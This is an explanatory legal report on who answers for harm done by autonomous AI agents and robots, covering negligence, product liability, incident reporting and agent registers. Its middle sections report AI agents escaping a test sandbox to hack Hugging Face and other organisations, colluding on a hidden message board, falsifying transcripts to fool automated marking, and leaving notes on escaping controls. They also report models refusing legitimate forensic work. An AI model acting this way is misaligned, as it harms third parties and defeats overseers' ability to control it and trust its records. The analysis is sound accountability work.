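# Legal responsibility for harm done by autonomous software and machines: attribution, liability and control

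## Who can be held responsible for what a machine does

An autonomous system is software or a machine that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Examples include self-driving cars, delivery robots and AI agents, which are AI models connected to tools such as a browser, a code interpreter or a set of accounts so that they can act as well as answer questions. When an autonomous system hurts someone or damages something, courts have to decide which person or company is legally responsible, because the system itself cannot be. AI has no legal personality, the status that allows a person or company to own things, make contracts and appear in court as a party. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, therefore concludes that nobody can sue or prosecute an AI system.

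Under current law, only a person or an organisation can be held responsible for harm done by a machine. SCL's *Liability for AI* reported that an expert group advising the European Commission saw no need in 2019 to give machines legal status, since existing persons or bodies can and should answer for the harm. Some researchers disagree. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) proposes a limited legal status for agents whose owner nobody can find.

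### Attribution, liability and control

Most of what follows refers to two invented cases. In the first, a wholesaler uses an AI agent to collect overdue invoices. The agent finds a customer's password in an old email, logs in to the customer's accounting system to check whether the invoices arrived, and corrupts a year of records. In the second, a supermarket runs a delivery robot that adjusts its routes from experience. The robot starts cutting through a front garden because this saves forty seconds, and it knocks down a pensioner there and breaks her hip.

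The first step is attribution, which means connecting the harm to a person, and it has a factual part and a legal part. Factual attribution means tracing an act to a particular system and to whoever was running it. The customer sees a login from an unfamiliar address and may not know that software was behind it, let alone whose. Legal attribution is the rule by which the law treats an act or its consequences as a given person's responsibility. The wholesaler's manager never told the agent to use that password, and server logs cannot settle whether the login legally counts as the wholesaler's act.

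Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or to bear a penalty for it. It does not follow automatically from attribution. A court can be sure that the supermarket ran the robot and still award the pensioner nothing, if her claim requires proof of carelessness and the supermarket was careful. Control means stopping the system. A judgment for damages two years later does not stop an agent that is still logged in, or forty other robots with the same software and the same tendency to enter front gardens.

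All three jobs get harder because no person chose the particular act. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, contrasts a vending machine with a spam filter. A programmer wrote the rule that makes the vending machine dispense a drink when someone inserts a coin and presses a button. The spam filter derives its own rules from examples, so neither its developer nor the business running it has fixed its behaviour entirely in advance.

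When a machine acts autonomously, there may be no human instruction to which the harm can be attributed. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes a task that an agent splits among thousands of subagents, after which no human can easily reconstruct the chain of decisions. Anyone assessing liability then has to look for an earlier mistake, in the training, the testing or the decision to switch the system on. Control is also harder because the act may surprise the people in charge, as it did in July 2026, when OpenAI models that had left a test environment broke into the company Hugging Face.

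### The people who might have to answer

Several businesses are involved in the wholesaler's agent. The developer is the laboratory that trained the underlying model, possibly on data that another firm collected and cleaned. A software company then adapted the model for debt collection, partly by training it further on examples of the work (fine-tuning) and partly by writing the programs that connect it to email and accounts. The wholesaler, which put the agent into service, is the deployer, and the clerk who typed in the task is the user. A hosting provider rents out the computers on which the agent runs. The victim's own conduct may matter too, since someone at the customer's office sent a password by email.

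The operator is the person or company running a given system when it causes harm, whichever of these roles they hold. Here the operator is the wholesaler, but it would be the developer if the agent had done the same thing during a laboratory test.

The companies that influence a system are often not the ones closest to the person it harms. The Law Commission gives the example of a hospital's diagnostic tool. The healthcare provider can stop using the tool at any moment but may have had little say in its design. The firm that prepared the data for fine-tuning has had no contact with patients, though it may have greatly influenced the tool's errors. The Commission considers it presently unclear which of them owes the patient a duty of care.

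Businesses in the chain can divide much of this responsibility among themselves by contract. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief on agents and liability, warns that the outcome tends to depend on bargaining power, so deployers often carry more of the legal burden than they should. The pensioner has no contract with anyone in the chain, so she has to rely on duties that the law imposes whether or not the parties agreed to them.

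In July 2026, barristers working for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published a Legal Statement on where those duties fall. The Taskforce, a body under the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, clarifies how English law applies to new technology. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports the Statement's conclusion that a developer's exposure to liability grows with the amount a system can do without human input. Another conclusion favours the largest laboratories. Whittaker, a lawyer who sat on the Statement's expert group, writes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that the developer of a general-purpose model will mostly escape liability for uses it could not foresee, while the maker of a narrowly targeted application probably will not. Both conclusions apply to an agent that is built on a general-purpose model and left to work alone.

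### Six kinds of legal rule

Most claims by injured people fall under tort law, which lets a victim recover money for a wrong without having a contract with the wrongdoer. The most common tort is negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care towards someone to whom the defendant owed it. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a briefing for the US Congress, gives the example of a motorist who looks at a phone instead of the road and causes a fatal crash. The claimant must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused an injury of a kind the law recognises. To prove causation, the claimant must show that the injury would not have happened but for the breach and that the link between them is direct enough, which usually means that the defendant could reasonably have anticipated such an injury. Courts are less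 willing to hear negligence claims for purely financial loss, such as lost revenue, and much of the harm an agent can cause is purely financial.

The Law Commission applies these elements to the example of a domestic robot that injures an infant while cleaning. The makers tested it vigorously, followed every standard, and never saw it hurt anyone, and nobody can find out why it did so this time. They would probably fail if they argued that the injury was unforeseeable, because the test is only whether harm of that sort was a foreseeable risk of the activity, however unlikely, not whether anyone could have predicted the mechanism. But if the makers took all reasonable precautions, they did not breach their duty, and the family's claim would still fail.

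Strict liability removes that obstacle because it does not require proof of carelessness. A contractor who blasts rock next to a row of houses typically pays for the cracked walls, however carefully the crew laid the charges. The claimant has to show that the defendant carried out the activity and that it caused the damage. But few activities qualify. Interface notes that the rule usually covers "abnormally dangerous activities", and it would take some argument to show that operating a grocery robot is one.

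Vicarious liability is one person's liability for another's wrong. If a van driver carelessly hits a cyclist on the delivery round, the employer pays, even if the employer did nothing wrong. The cyclist must prove that the driver was negligent, was an employee, and was on the employer's business at the time. Whittaker explains that under English law nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system, because it is not a legal person. The wholesaler therefore cannot be held liable for the agent as if it were an employee, but it could still be vicariously liable for a clerk who used the agent wrongfully.

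Product liability falls on whoever makes or sells defective goods, and it is strict, so the claimant does not have to prove carelessness. In the American version described by the Congressional Research Service, the claimant must prove that a commercial seller sold the product, that it was defective at the time of sale, and that the defect caused an injury. The Taskforce's lawyers give the example of a fridge that catches fire and burns down a house. The owner needs to show that the fridge was defective, and it makes no difference whether a bad capacitor or an AI component started the fire. APIL, which speaks for British claimants' injury lawyers, considers this far too optimistic, because a manufacturer may not admit liability and has the money to argue about the AI system's part in the fire. The two invented cases differ more fundamentally, because the robot is plainly a product, whereas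 Whittaker reports that software on its own probably is not one under the United Kingdom's 1987 statute.

Criminal liability differs in that a prosecutor brings the case and must prove it beyond reasonable doubt. Most offences also require a particular state of mind. A witness who gives false evidence commits perjury only if the witness knew it was false or did not believe it to be true. Some offences require less, and a careless driver who kills someone can go to prison without having meant any harm. The Law Commission imagines a company whose AI system writes to investors, learns that false statements sell better, and sends them without any employee reading them. Because the company did not know about the false statements, a prosecutor would have to show that it was reckless, meaning it was aware of the risk and took it unreasonably, and might well fail.

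Regulation can apply before anyone has suffered harm. An inspector can order a van with bald tyres off the road even if it has never hit anybody, and the driver needs a licence before setting out. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024 with duties that start in stages, regulates AI systems in the same way. A regulator has only to show that the company broke the rule, without a claimant or proof of injury. Such rules also matter to victims, because courts consider legal requirements and industry standards when they decide what reasonable care would have been.

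### Which law applies where

In the United States, tort law is mainly state law, and judges developed most of it case by case. The same robot accident can therefore lead to different rulings in Ohio and Texas. Congress can override state law, but only where the Constitution gives it the power to do so, as the Congressional Research Service points out. It has more freedom to set procedure in the federal courts, including the rules on expert witnesses, which matter a lot in cases about how a model works internally. Federal law also covers computer intrusion and safety standards for new vehicles.

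The European Union's central legislation is most detailed on the rules that apply before harm occurs. Liability law remains mostly national, with product liability the main exception, according to Inside Privacy's *Commission Expert Group Report on Liability for Emerging Digital Technologies*. A pedestrian injured in Lyon would bring a negligence claim under French law and a product claim under rules that France shares with the other member states.

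England and Wales have a common-law system like that of most American states. Judges developed its negligence law, and statutes add rules on products and automated vehicles. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, the Taskforce's Legal Statement by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, covers only unintended harm. It is helpful but is not law. Courts would have to agree with its analysis, and very few AI cases have reached them. Weapons in war are not covered here because they come under the separate law of armed conflict.

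### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers doubt that we can always find a responsible person, even with perfect evidence. The classic statement of this view, Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, which requires that they know the relevant facts and can choose between alternatives. This principle works well enough for ordinary machines. Someone who burns down the house with a candle that worked normally is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. The operating manual, or the common understanding that takes its place, marks the point at which control passes from the manufacturer to the user.

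A machine that keeps learning after it is sold complicates this division. Matthias imagines a robot dog that discovers by trial and error that galloping saves battery power, and then runs into a small child. No manual described the gallop, so the parents could not have expected it. The manufacturer did not program the gallop and could not have removed every such error beforehand, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors. Matthias concludes that nobody had enough control to be justly held responsible. He also thinks it is unrealistic to give up such machines.

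The usual reply is that a human decision always comes first. People built the robot dog, sold it, and switched it on in a flat with a child in it, and all of them could have known that it would do things no one had listed. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press volume, adds that unpredictability increases a developer's duty to think about bad outcomes in advance. The Law Commission makes a similar point about negligence when it says that "with AI, unexpected outcomes are expected". Real dogs offer a partial precedent, since no person chooses a dog's bite. Farrar reports on a Harvard group that would model responsibility for AI on medieval English rules about dogs and their owners.

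Matthias partly anticipated this objection. In a footnote, he allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning machine without properly warning of its dangers, but he sets this aside as a different point. His critics would say it is the main point. They still need to explain how much responsibility can rest on a decision to build or run a system when the harm comes much later and in a way nobody imagined. Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, although strict liability has never required the kind of control he has in mind.

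In many of the cases people call responsibility gaps, someone is responsible, but it is hard to find them or to divide the responsibility among several people. The Cambridge chapter gives the example of a walker who steps in chewing gum. Whoever dropped it is to blame but is long gone. The wholesaler's customer, who has a year of corrupted records and a login from an unknown address, is in the same position. The chapter also recalls the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 with the loss of nearly 200 lives. A crewman had slept while the doors stood open, nobody had checked them, and the designers had left out safeguards. Several people were responsible, and the difficulty was deciding how much each should answer for.

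## Finding out what a system did and who ran it

For a week in July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for people to share, was in much the same position as the wholesaler's customer. It knew that someone had broken in, and it had a detailed record of what the intruder had done, but it did not know who was operating the intruder. The operator was OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, but OpenAI did not know this for most of that week.

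### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI had been measuring how well its models could hack. It used ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which an agent has to find and exploit weaknesses in software. It had turned off some of the safeguards that normally stop its models from carrying out attacks, since these would have hidden what the models could do. The agents ran in a sandbox, a test environment meant to keep them off the public internet, but it contained an internal service for fetching software packages. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents exploited a flaw in that service to reach the public internet from 8 July onwards. There they found login credentials that other people had left exposed. Between 11 and 13 July they used these and flaws in Hugging Face's software to get into the company's production systems, which run its live service. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July.

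The public first heard of the break-in on 16 July, from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). By then the company had fixed the vulnerabilities, reported the matter to law enforcement and worked out that an autonomous agent was responsible. It could not tell which model the agent used, but supposed it was either a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the trained parameters so that anyone can run or alter it. Both guesses were wrong, because an unreleased research model had carried out most of the break-in while its developer was testing it.

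OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged odd activity inside OpenAI's research network, but nothing yet linked this to the break-in. On 20 July OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials in files from an outside storage account that the agents had been using, and warned Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because its intruder had stolen them. In its own investigation, Hugging Face had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) stated publicly that its models had carried out the break-in.

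Hugging Face therefore did not know whose agents these were until nine days after the first entry into its production systems and a week after the attack ended. It found out because OpenAI recognised the files and called. If OpenAI had quietly deleted the files, Hugging Face would still have had the server name, a good clue, but would have needed the police or a court to follow it up.

Much of the detailed record comes from a machine that belonged to neither company. The agents had taken over a program run by a customer of the cloud provider Modal, and they launched the attack from there. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the timeline Hugging Face published on 27 July. While trying to stop the intrusion, Hugging Face's staff retrieved some of the agents' logs from this machine. They matched these against their own server records and reconstructed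 about 17,600 actions, but there may have been others they could not recover.

Hugging Face says nobody could have investigated the attack by hand in a reasonable time, in a passage that skybrian reproduces in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. The few actions that succeeded were scattered among thousands that failed. The company first tried commercial AI models, which refused much of the work because their guardrails could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies these models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face then switched to an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which it could run on its own computers. A small business with a year of corrupted accounts is unlikely to have that option, or even to obtain the intruder's logs.

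The evidence also pointed to people who had done nothing wrong. OpenAI found that its agents had used four accounts on four other services, using credentials that the account holders had exposed by mistake. Early news reports said the agents had broken into Modal itself, and Hugging Face had to amend its timeline to make clear that they had not. An investigator who traced the network traffic back one step would have reached Modal's customer, who was another victim.

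### How long the attack lasted

Published accounts give very different lengths for the attack, mainly because they count from different starting points. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, notes that Hugging Face later corrected its wording to separate the whole campaign from the part inside its systems. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) starts even earlier. Two staff members of the AI evaluation organisation METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices for that investigation.

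| Period | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Under 13 hours | From running code on one Hugging Face machine to administrator-level access across several groups of machines | OpenAI |
| About two and a half days (11–13 July) | Activity inside Hugging Face's systems | Dubach |
| About four and a half days (9 July, 02:28 UTC, to 13 July, 14:14 UTC) | First to last recovered action | Hugging Face's timeline, in Schneier |
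| 8–13 July | From first internet access to the end of the attack | OpenAI |
| 26 June–13 July | Period open to the independent investigation | Wijk and colleagues |

The dates of 8 and 9 July may differ only because of time zones, since 02:28 UTC on 9 July was still the evening of 8 July in California. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, written before the timeline came out, reports more than 17,000 actions in "a matter of hours", but in the recovered logs they are spread over days.

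### How far to trust the logs

Wijk and colleagues found that about 700 agents joined the attack, although Hugging Face had written about "the agent". These were among roughly 1,200 agents that had been exchanging messages on an improvised message board, even though OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. Wijk and colleagues also question whether the agents were trying to steal the answers to the test, as both companies had said. The messages suggest that the agents mostly wanted to learn how the automatic marking worked so that they could fool it.

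Many of the agents therefore looked for ways to falsify the record of their own actions. In about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated, agents had succeeded in a few places, making the record show one command while a different one ran. The falsifications were small and aimed at the marking software, not at human investigators. But a court cannot assume that the commands in such a transcript are the ones that ran. The obvious precaution is to keep the log where the agent cannot write to it, and to compare it with the victim's own records, as Hugging Face did.

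The records that would matter most in a lawsuit were all in OpenAI's hands. Its report says that in late May an internal team saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call advised there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the package service. They took the service offline, and testing resumed on 7 July, a day before the agents got out again. Hugging Face could not have discovered any of this from its own servers. In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, published before the technical report, outside experts complained that they could not properly assess the failure without more information from OpenAI.

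### Victims who noticed nothing

Hugging Face caught its intruder, but Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, discovered break-ins by its own models when it searched the records of its hacking tests after OpenAI's admission. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three cases, among 141,006 test runs reviewed, in which Claude had broken into a real organisation. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but it and the testing firm Irregular had misunderstood each other, and Irregular's test environment was connected to the internet. In one case the invented target happened to share its name with a real company, and the model attacked the real company.

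The earliest of these incidents happened in April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, found all three cases by the next day and notified the organisations on 27 July, though it could reach only two of them at first. Neither had noticed anything. Without the review, they would probably never have known they had a claim against anyone.

Anthropic's first search also missed a batch of transcripts, which the company found in August while gathering material for METR. The batch contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no further case as serious. The wider search is reassuring about Anthropic, though the company was still checking itself. KQED pointed out in July that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed failures of this kind. Other developers may have had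 none, or may not have looked. The Decoder reports that METR, which has documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies, wants them to log such events systematically and have independent researchers investigate the worst.

Anthropic also changed its interpretation of the logs. In July it wrote, based on the models' written reasoning, that the models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. After a closer study it concluded that it had relied too heavily on that reasoning, since at least one model had explained away strong evidence that its targets were real. Such reasoning may not establish guilt or innocence, though lawyers will be tempted to use it that way.

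In the smallest incident, which did not involve a break-in, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website in July 2026. The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic took two months to detect and report the incident, and the police called the delay "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026). The police had the tip all along but had no reason to think that a machine had written it.

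### Duties to keep records and report

Few laws would have required the operator to tell anyone about these incidents. The EU's AI Act has the most detailed rules, but they mainly cover "high-risk" systems. These include AI used for listed purposes, such as recruitment and credit scoring, or as a safety component in certain regulated products. A high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The provider (roughly the developer) and the deployer must each keep the logs they control for at least six months.

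The provider must also report serious incidents to a national authority. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, serious damage to property or the environment, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider usually has 15 days to report after becoming aware of an incident, but only ten for a death and two for disruption of critical infrastructure. Under the original Act, these rules would start on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to December 2027 and August 2028. Chasing overdue invoices is not one of the listed uses, so the rules would probably not apply to the wholesaler's agent.

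Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to track serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* warns that these rules may not cover the model that carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face. The rules apply to models that a company places on the EU market, and OpenAI kept this one for internal research. The argument for covering the other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, is stronger because it came out in the same month as the attack. It would be odd if the duty to report a single attack depended on which model issued a given command.

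California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. KQED explains that the Hugging Face incident fell outside the law because nobody was killed or injured, the harm was not catastrophic, and the law excludes safety evaluations of this kind. The last point is slightly open to argument. Reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. OpenAI designed its test to provoke hacking, but nobody planned for the agents to falsify transcripts, so the exclusion arguably doesn't cover the falsification. A prosecutor would still have to prove the increased risk of catastrophe. Even when the law requires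 a report, the report goes to the state, which need not pass it on to the victim.

American rules for self-driving vehicles use a more practical trigger. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal vehicle-safety regulator, has ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving. Under the June 2025 version of the order, a company must report a serious crash within five days if the system was active at any point in the thirty seconds before impact. A crash is serious if, for example, someone died or went to hospital, an airbag inflated, or the car hit a pedestrian or cyclist. Less serious crashes of fully automated vehicles go into monthly reports. Nobody has to decide first whether the software was at fault. The thirty-second window also stops a company from leaving out a crash because the system handed control back to the driver just before impact.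 The order would not apply if the supermarket's robot knocked down the pensioner in her garden, because the robot is not a motor vehicle.

A company may also delete its records before anyone asks for them. In August 2026, 15 state attorneys general demanded in a letter that OpenAI keep all documents, data and communications potentially relevant to the Hugging Face breach. They also wanted it to stop the tests in question until it could show they were safe, according to Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Stan (2026), in *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*, adds that the demand covers any notes the agent had left "for future versions of itself" on escaping OpenAI's controls.

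A letter of this kind has force, even though it is not a court order, because American law generally requires a company to preserve evidence once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit. After such a letter, OpenAI can hardly claim that it did not expect a lawsuit, and California did sue in November. If a company deliberately destroys electronic records after that duty begins, a judge can tell the jury to assume that they were unfavourable to the company. The duty protects records that still existed in August, but it cannot recover a log that the company never kept or had routinely deleted in June.

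### Tying a machine to a person

The law solved the problem of identifying cars long ago. The state issues a number, requires the owner to display it where a bystander can read it, and keeps a register that links it to a person. The police can stop a car that has no plate. The register lists the car's keeper, who may not have been driving, so British law makes it an offence for the keeper to refuse to name the driver. Criminals clone plates, but most drivers have no practical way to keep a car on the road without a plate.

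In the United States, owners must register all but the lightest recreational drones and mark them with the registration number, but nobody can read that number on a drone a hundred metres up. Since September 2023 most registered drones have therefore also had to use Remote ID, a radio signal that anyone nearby can pick up with a suitable phone. A standard drone broadcasts an identification number, its position, height and speed, the time, and the position of the person controlling it. The broadcast doesn't include a name, but the Federal Aviation Administration, which keeps the register, can match the identification number to one and share it with the police. The EU has required a similar broadcast from many drones since January 2024, and the United Kingdom began phasing one in from January 2026.

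Pilots have objected to broadcasting where they are standing. One argued in court that the American rule was an unconstitutional search, but a federal appeals court rejected the argument in 2022. The more serious weakness is that a hobbyist can build a drone without the transmitter, or remove it. The police then have no name to look up, but the missing signal is itself suspicious, and they can look for the pilot, who is probably within a few kilometres. Many American states that allow delivery robots on pavements have a simpler requirement, a label with the operator's name and contact details that a bystander can read.

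Software leaves traces too, though nobody designed them for this purpose. Every connection comes from a network address, which belongs to an internet provider or a cloud company. That company usually knows which customer was using the address at the time and has a name, an email address and a payment card on file. The wholesaler's customer could ask a court to order the company to disclose these details. English courts can make such an order against a business that became involved in someone else's wrongdoing, even innocently. American claimants can sue an unnamed defendant and then subpoena the records. In the wholesaler's case this would probably work within weeks, if the logs still existed.

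It works much less well against an operator who hides, because each record is only as reliable as the check behind it, and one lax provider can let an operator get around the careful ones. In one of the Anthropic incidents, the agent needed an email address to open an account on a public software registry, but the email services it tried required a phone number. It could not find a free number or get money to pay for one. It then found another free email provider with laxer checks, opened the registry account and uploaded a malicious package, which 15 real systems installed.

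Governments have considered making computing providers check their customers as banks do. An American executive order of January 2021 told the Department of Commerce to require cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers. The department published a draft rule in January 2024, which would also have made the companies report foreign customers who trained very powerful models. A later executive order had called for those reports, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The 2024 rule is a proposal and binds nobody until the department makes it final. A final rule like this would still not cover American customers, companies such as OpenAI that test models in their own research environment, or anyone who runs an open-weight model on a good home computer.

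### Identifiers and registers for agents

Several proposals would give agents identifiers that work like number plates. In the best known, *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan, Ezell and colleagues propose an identifier for each instance, meaning one running copy of a system, such as a single chat session. Thousands of copies of one model can be working for thousands of people at once, and a claimant needs to find the copy that did the damage. They compare this with aviation, where investigators want to know about a particular Boeing 747 as well as about the type.

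In outline, the scheme would have the deployer create an identifier when it starts the agent and attach information to it, such as the underlying system, its safety certificates and whom to contact if the agent malfunctions. The agent would present the identifier when dealing with a website, a business or another agent. The other side would look it up to decide whether to go ahead, and would know whom to call if something went wrong later. A follow-up paper, *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025), adds identity binding, which ties the agent or its actions to a legal person. As with Remote ID, the public would not have to see that person's name. The deployer could hold the name and release it when a court asks, which would ease some of the worry that identifiers let websites track everyone who uses an agent.

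An operator who wants to stay hidden will omit the identifier or attach a false one. Cryptographic signatures make identifiers hard to forge, but an operator can still choose not to sign. The proposal therefore relies on the parties an agent deals with to refuse unidentified agents. Refusal is an effective sanction against an agent that has to book flights or make payments, but not against one that breaks in. To turn away unidentified agents, a website must also first be able to tell whether a visitor is an agent or a person.

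In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, which asked how companies should identify their agents, limit what they may do and record what they do. NIST's technical standards are mostly voluntary for private companies. At present a company may let an agent work through an employee's account. If the wholesaler does this, its records will show that the clerk opened the old email, and the clerk may have trouble proving that the agent did. The remedy is to give the agent its own account with only the permissions it needs, and to log each action together with the person who authorised the task.

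This would help a great deal in a dispute between the wholesaler, its clerk and the software supplier, but it would help the customer less. The agent logged in with the customer's own password, so the customer's system recorded its actions as those of an employee of the customer, whatever identity the agent had at the wholesaler. The log is also less useful if the operator who controls it wants to conceal something.

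The most ambitious of the three is the "Autonomy Under Law Architecture" of Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*. They argue that current technical protocols can prove that an agent exists and has permission to use a system, but cannot show who is legally responsible for it or whether the permission was valid. Under their plan, an independent register lists each AI system as a legal object linked to at least one identified legal person. Each registered system is then cryptographically tied to a "smart legal instrument", a set of legal terms that a computer can apply. Before the agent acts, software checks the act against these terms, including the legislation and court decisions in force at that moment. The responsible person's authority can also expire or otherwise end, and the plan includes a way to revoke it, which they call a legal kill switch.

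Checking each act against current law would be hard for software, because lawyers often disagree about what the law is. *Law at the Speed of AI* itself leaves empirical testing as an open question. But the register could exist without the automated legal checks, and it would be enough to settle the question that Hugging Face could not answer for a week, as long as the agent was listed.

The weak point of a registration scheme is that it depends on operators registering their agents. To press them to do so, Blycha and colleagues want organisations to admit only registered agents, and they discuss making registration a condition of taking part in the economy. They also list participants outside the framework among its limits. Someone who runs an open-weight model on a home computer and uses stolen passwords doesn't need any organisation to admit their agent. An agent that copies itself onto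 strangers' machines may have no operator left to register it.

OpenAI was a different kind of hard case because it was willing to cooperate once it knew its agents were involved. Even if it had registered its research model and given every agent an identifier, the agents would still have used other people's accounts and attacked from another company's rented machine, and none of that traffic would have needed to carry the identifier. A register might have given Hugging Face a number to call once it had found OpenAI's server name in its evidence. The evidence linking the attack to OpenAI was that server name, a shared storage account and two stolen credentials that appeared in both companies' files.

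## Claims for carelessness and for acts done on someone's behalf

Suppose the wholesaler's customer has traced the login, knows whose agent corrupted its accounts, and wants to recover the cost of rebuilding a year of records. The two companies have a sales contract, but few such contracts have terms about software that logs in to the buyer's systems. The customer will therefore probably claim in negligence, where it must prove a duty of care, a breach, causation, and a kind of loss that courts compensate.

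### Whether anyone owed a duty

The pensioner has little trouble establishing a duty of care, since a supermarket that sends a heavy machine along pavements owes care to the people it might hit. The customer's position is weaker because its loss may be purely financial, and weaker still against the model's developer, which has never heard of the customer.

In most American states, a judge considers at this stage whether the harm was foreseeable and can end the case before a jury hears it. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) reports that a few states, including Arizona and Wisconsin, leave foreseeability to later stages, but that most courts examine the particular injury or risk. Defendants can take advantage of this, because a harm seems less foreseeable the more narrowly they describe it. Almost anyone would foresee that an agent with access to a company's email might misuse what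 it found there, but hardly anyone would foresee that a debt-collection agent would take a password from an old email to check on some invoices.

Abungu wants judges to use the broad description and to accept as foreseeable that autonomous agents may injure people through malfunction, misuse or misaligned goals. The argument is that developers chose to build opaque and unpredictable systems because these perform better, and should not benefit from that choice in court. This argument is more convincing for autonomy than for opacity. A developer can decide whether an agent needs approval before it logs in somewhere, but nobody yet knows how to build an equally capable model whose workings are easy to follow. The proposal also covers only personal injury, so it would not help the customer.

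A&O Shearman's *AI liability* reports the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's view that, in England, an application developer is more likely to have assumed a duty of care if it has issued updates to deal with risks. The firm thinks developers will issue updates despite this disincentive, because leaving a known fault unrepaired makes both an accident and a finding of carelessness more likely.

### What a careful company would have done

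A clerk who used a stranger's password would have done something wrong, but software cannot be careless in the legal sense, so the customer has to find a careless human decision. The wholesaler may have given the agent access to the whole mailbox when it needed only the unpaid invoices, or let it log in to new systems without asking anyone. According to *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026), an English court would often look at how the defendant chose and tested the system, and whether it was reasonable to use AI for the job at all.

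American lawyers often express the standard as a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor with nobody aboard. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a precaution is required if its burden (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) times the size of the loss (L), or B < P × L.

In a hypothetical example with invented figures, a developer is about to run a month of hacking tests and must decide whether to cut the test environment off from the internet. If an agent gets out and breaks into another company, the damage averages $30 million.

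| Option | Cost of precaution | Chance of a break-in | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the environment connected | $0 | 2% | $600,000 | $600,000 |
| Allow only approved sites, with staff on call | $60,000 | 1% | $300,000 | $360,000 |
| Cut the connection | $400,000 | 0.5% | $150,000 | $550,000 |

Agents may still find a way out after the connection is cut, as OpenAI's did through a service for fetching software packages. But cutting it lowers the expected harm by $450,000 and costs $400,000, so a developer that leaves the environment fully connected is negligent. For a developer that already restricts its agents to approved sites, cutting the connection would cost another $340,000 and prevent only $150,000 of expected harm, so the test does not require it.

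Suppose a monitoring tool raises an alert in the first week, and the developer realises that every probability is three times the figure in the table. The extra $340,000 would then prevent $450,000 of expected harm, and the developer should cut the connection. OpenAI had warnings in May and June before its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and a claimant would rely heavily on those warnings.

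P is the hardest number to find for autonomous systems. Nobody has decades of accident records for agents, but developers can no longer say that they have no data. Anthropic first found three break-ins in 141,006 test runs, or about one in 47,000. At that rate, a programme of 10,000 runs would have roughly a 19% chance of at least one break-in. This estimate is crude because the runs differed a lot and Anthropic's first search missed a fourth case.

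A company that never searches its logs has no such figure to explain. Rane (2026) warns in *The Foreseeability Paradox* that the foreseeability of AI harm depends largely on investigation by the system's creators, who currently have little incentive to investigate. Ramakrishnan raises the same concern about tort liability in general in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* and concludes that tort liability needs to be combined with regulation. Negligence law partly addresses this problem, because it also covers what a reasonable company would have known. But if no company has looked, a court would struggle to determine what a reasonable one would have found.

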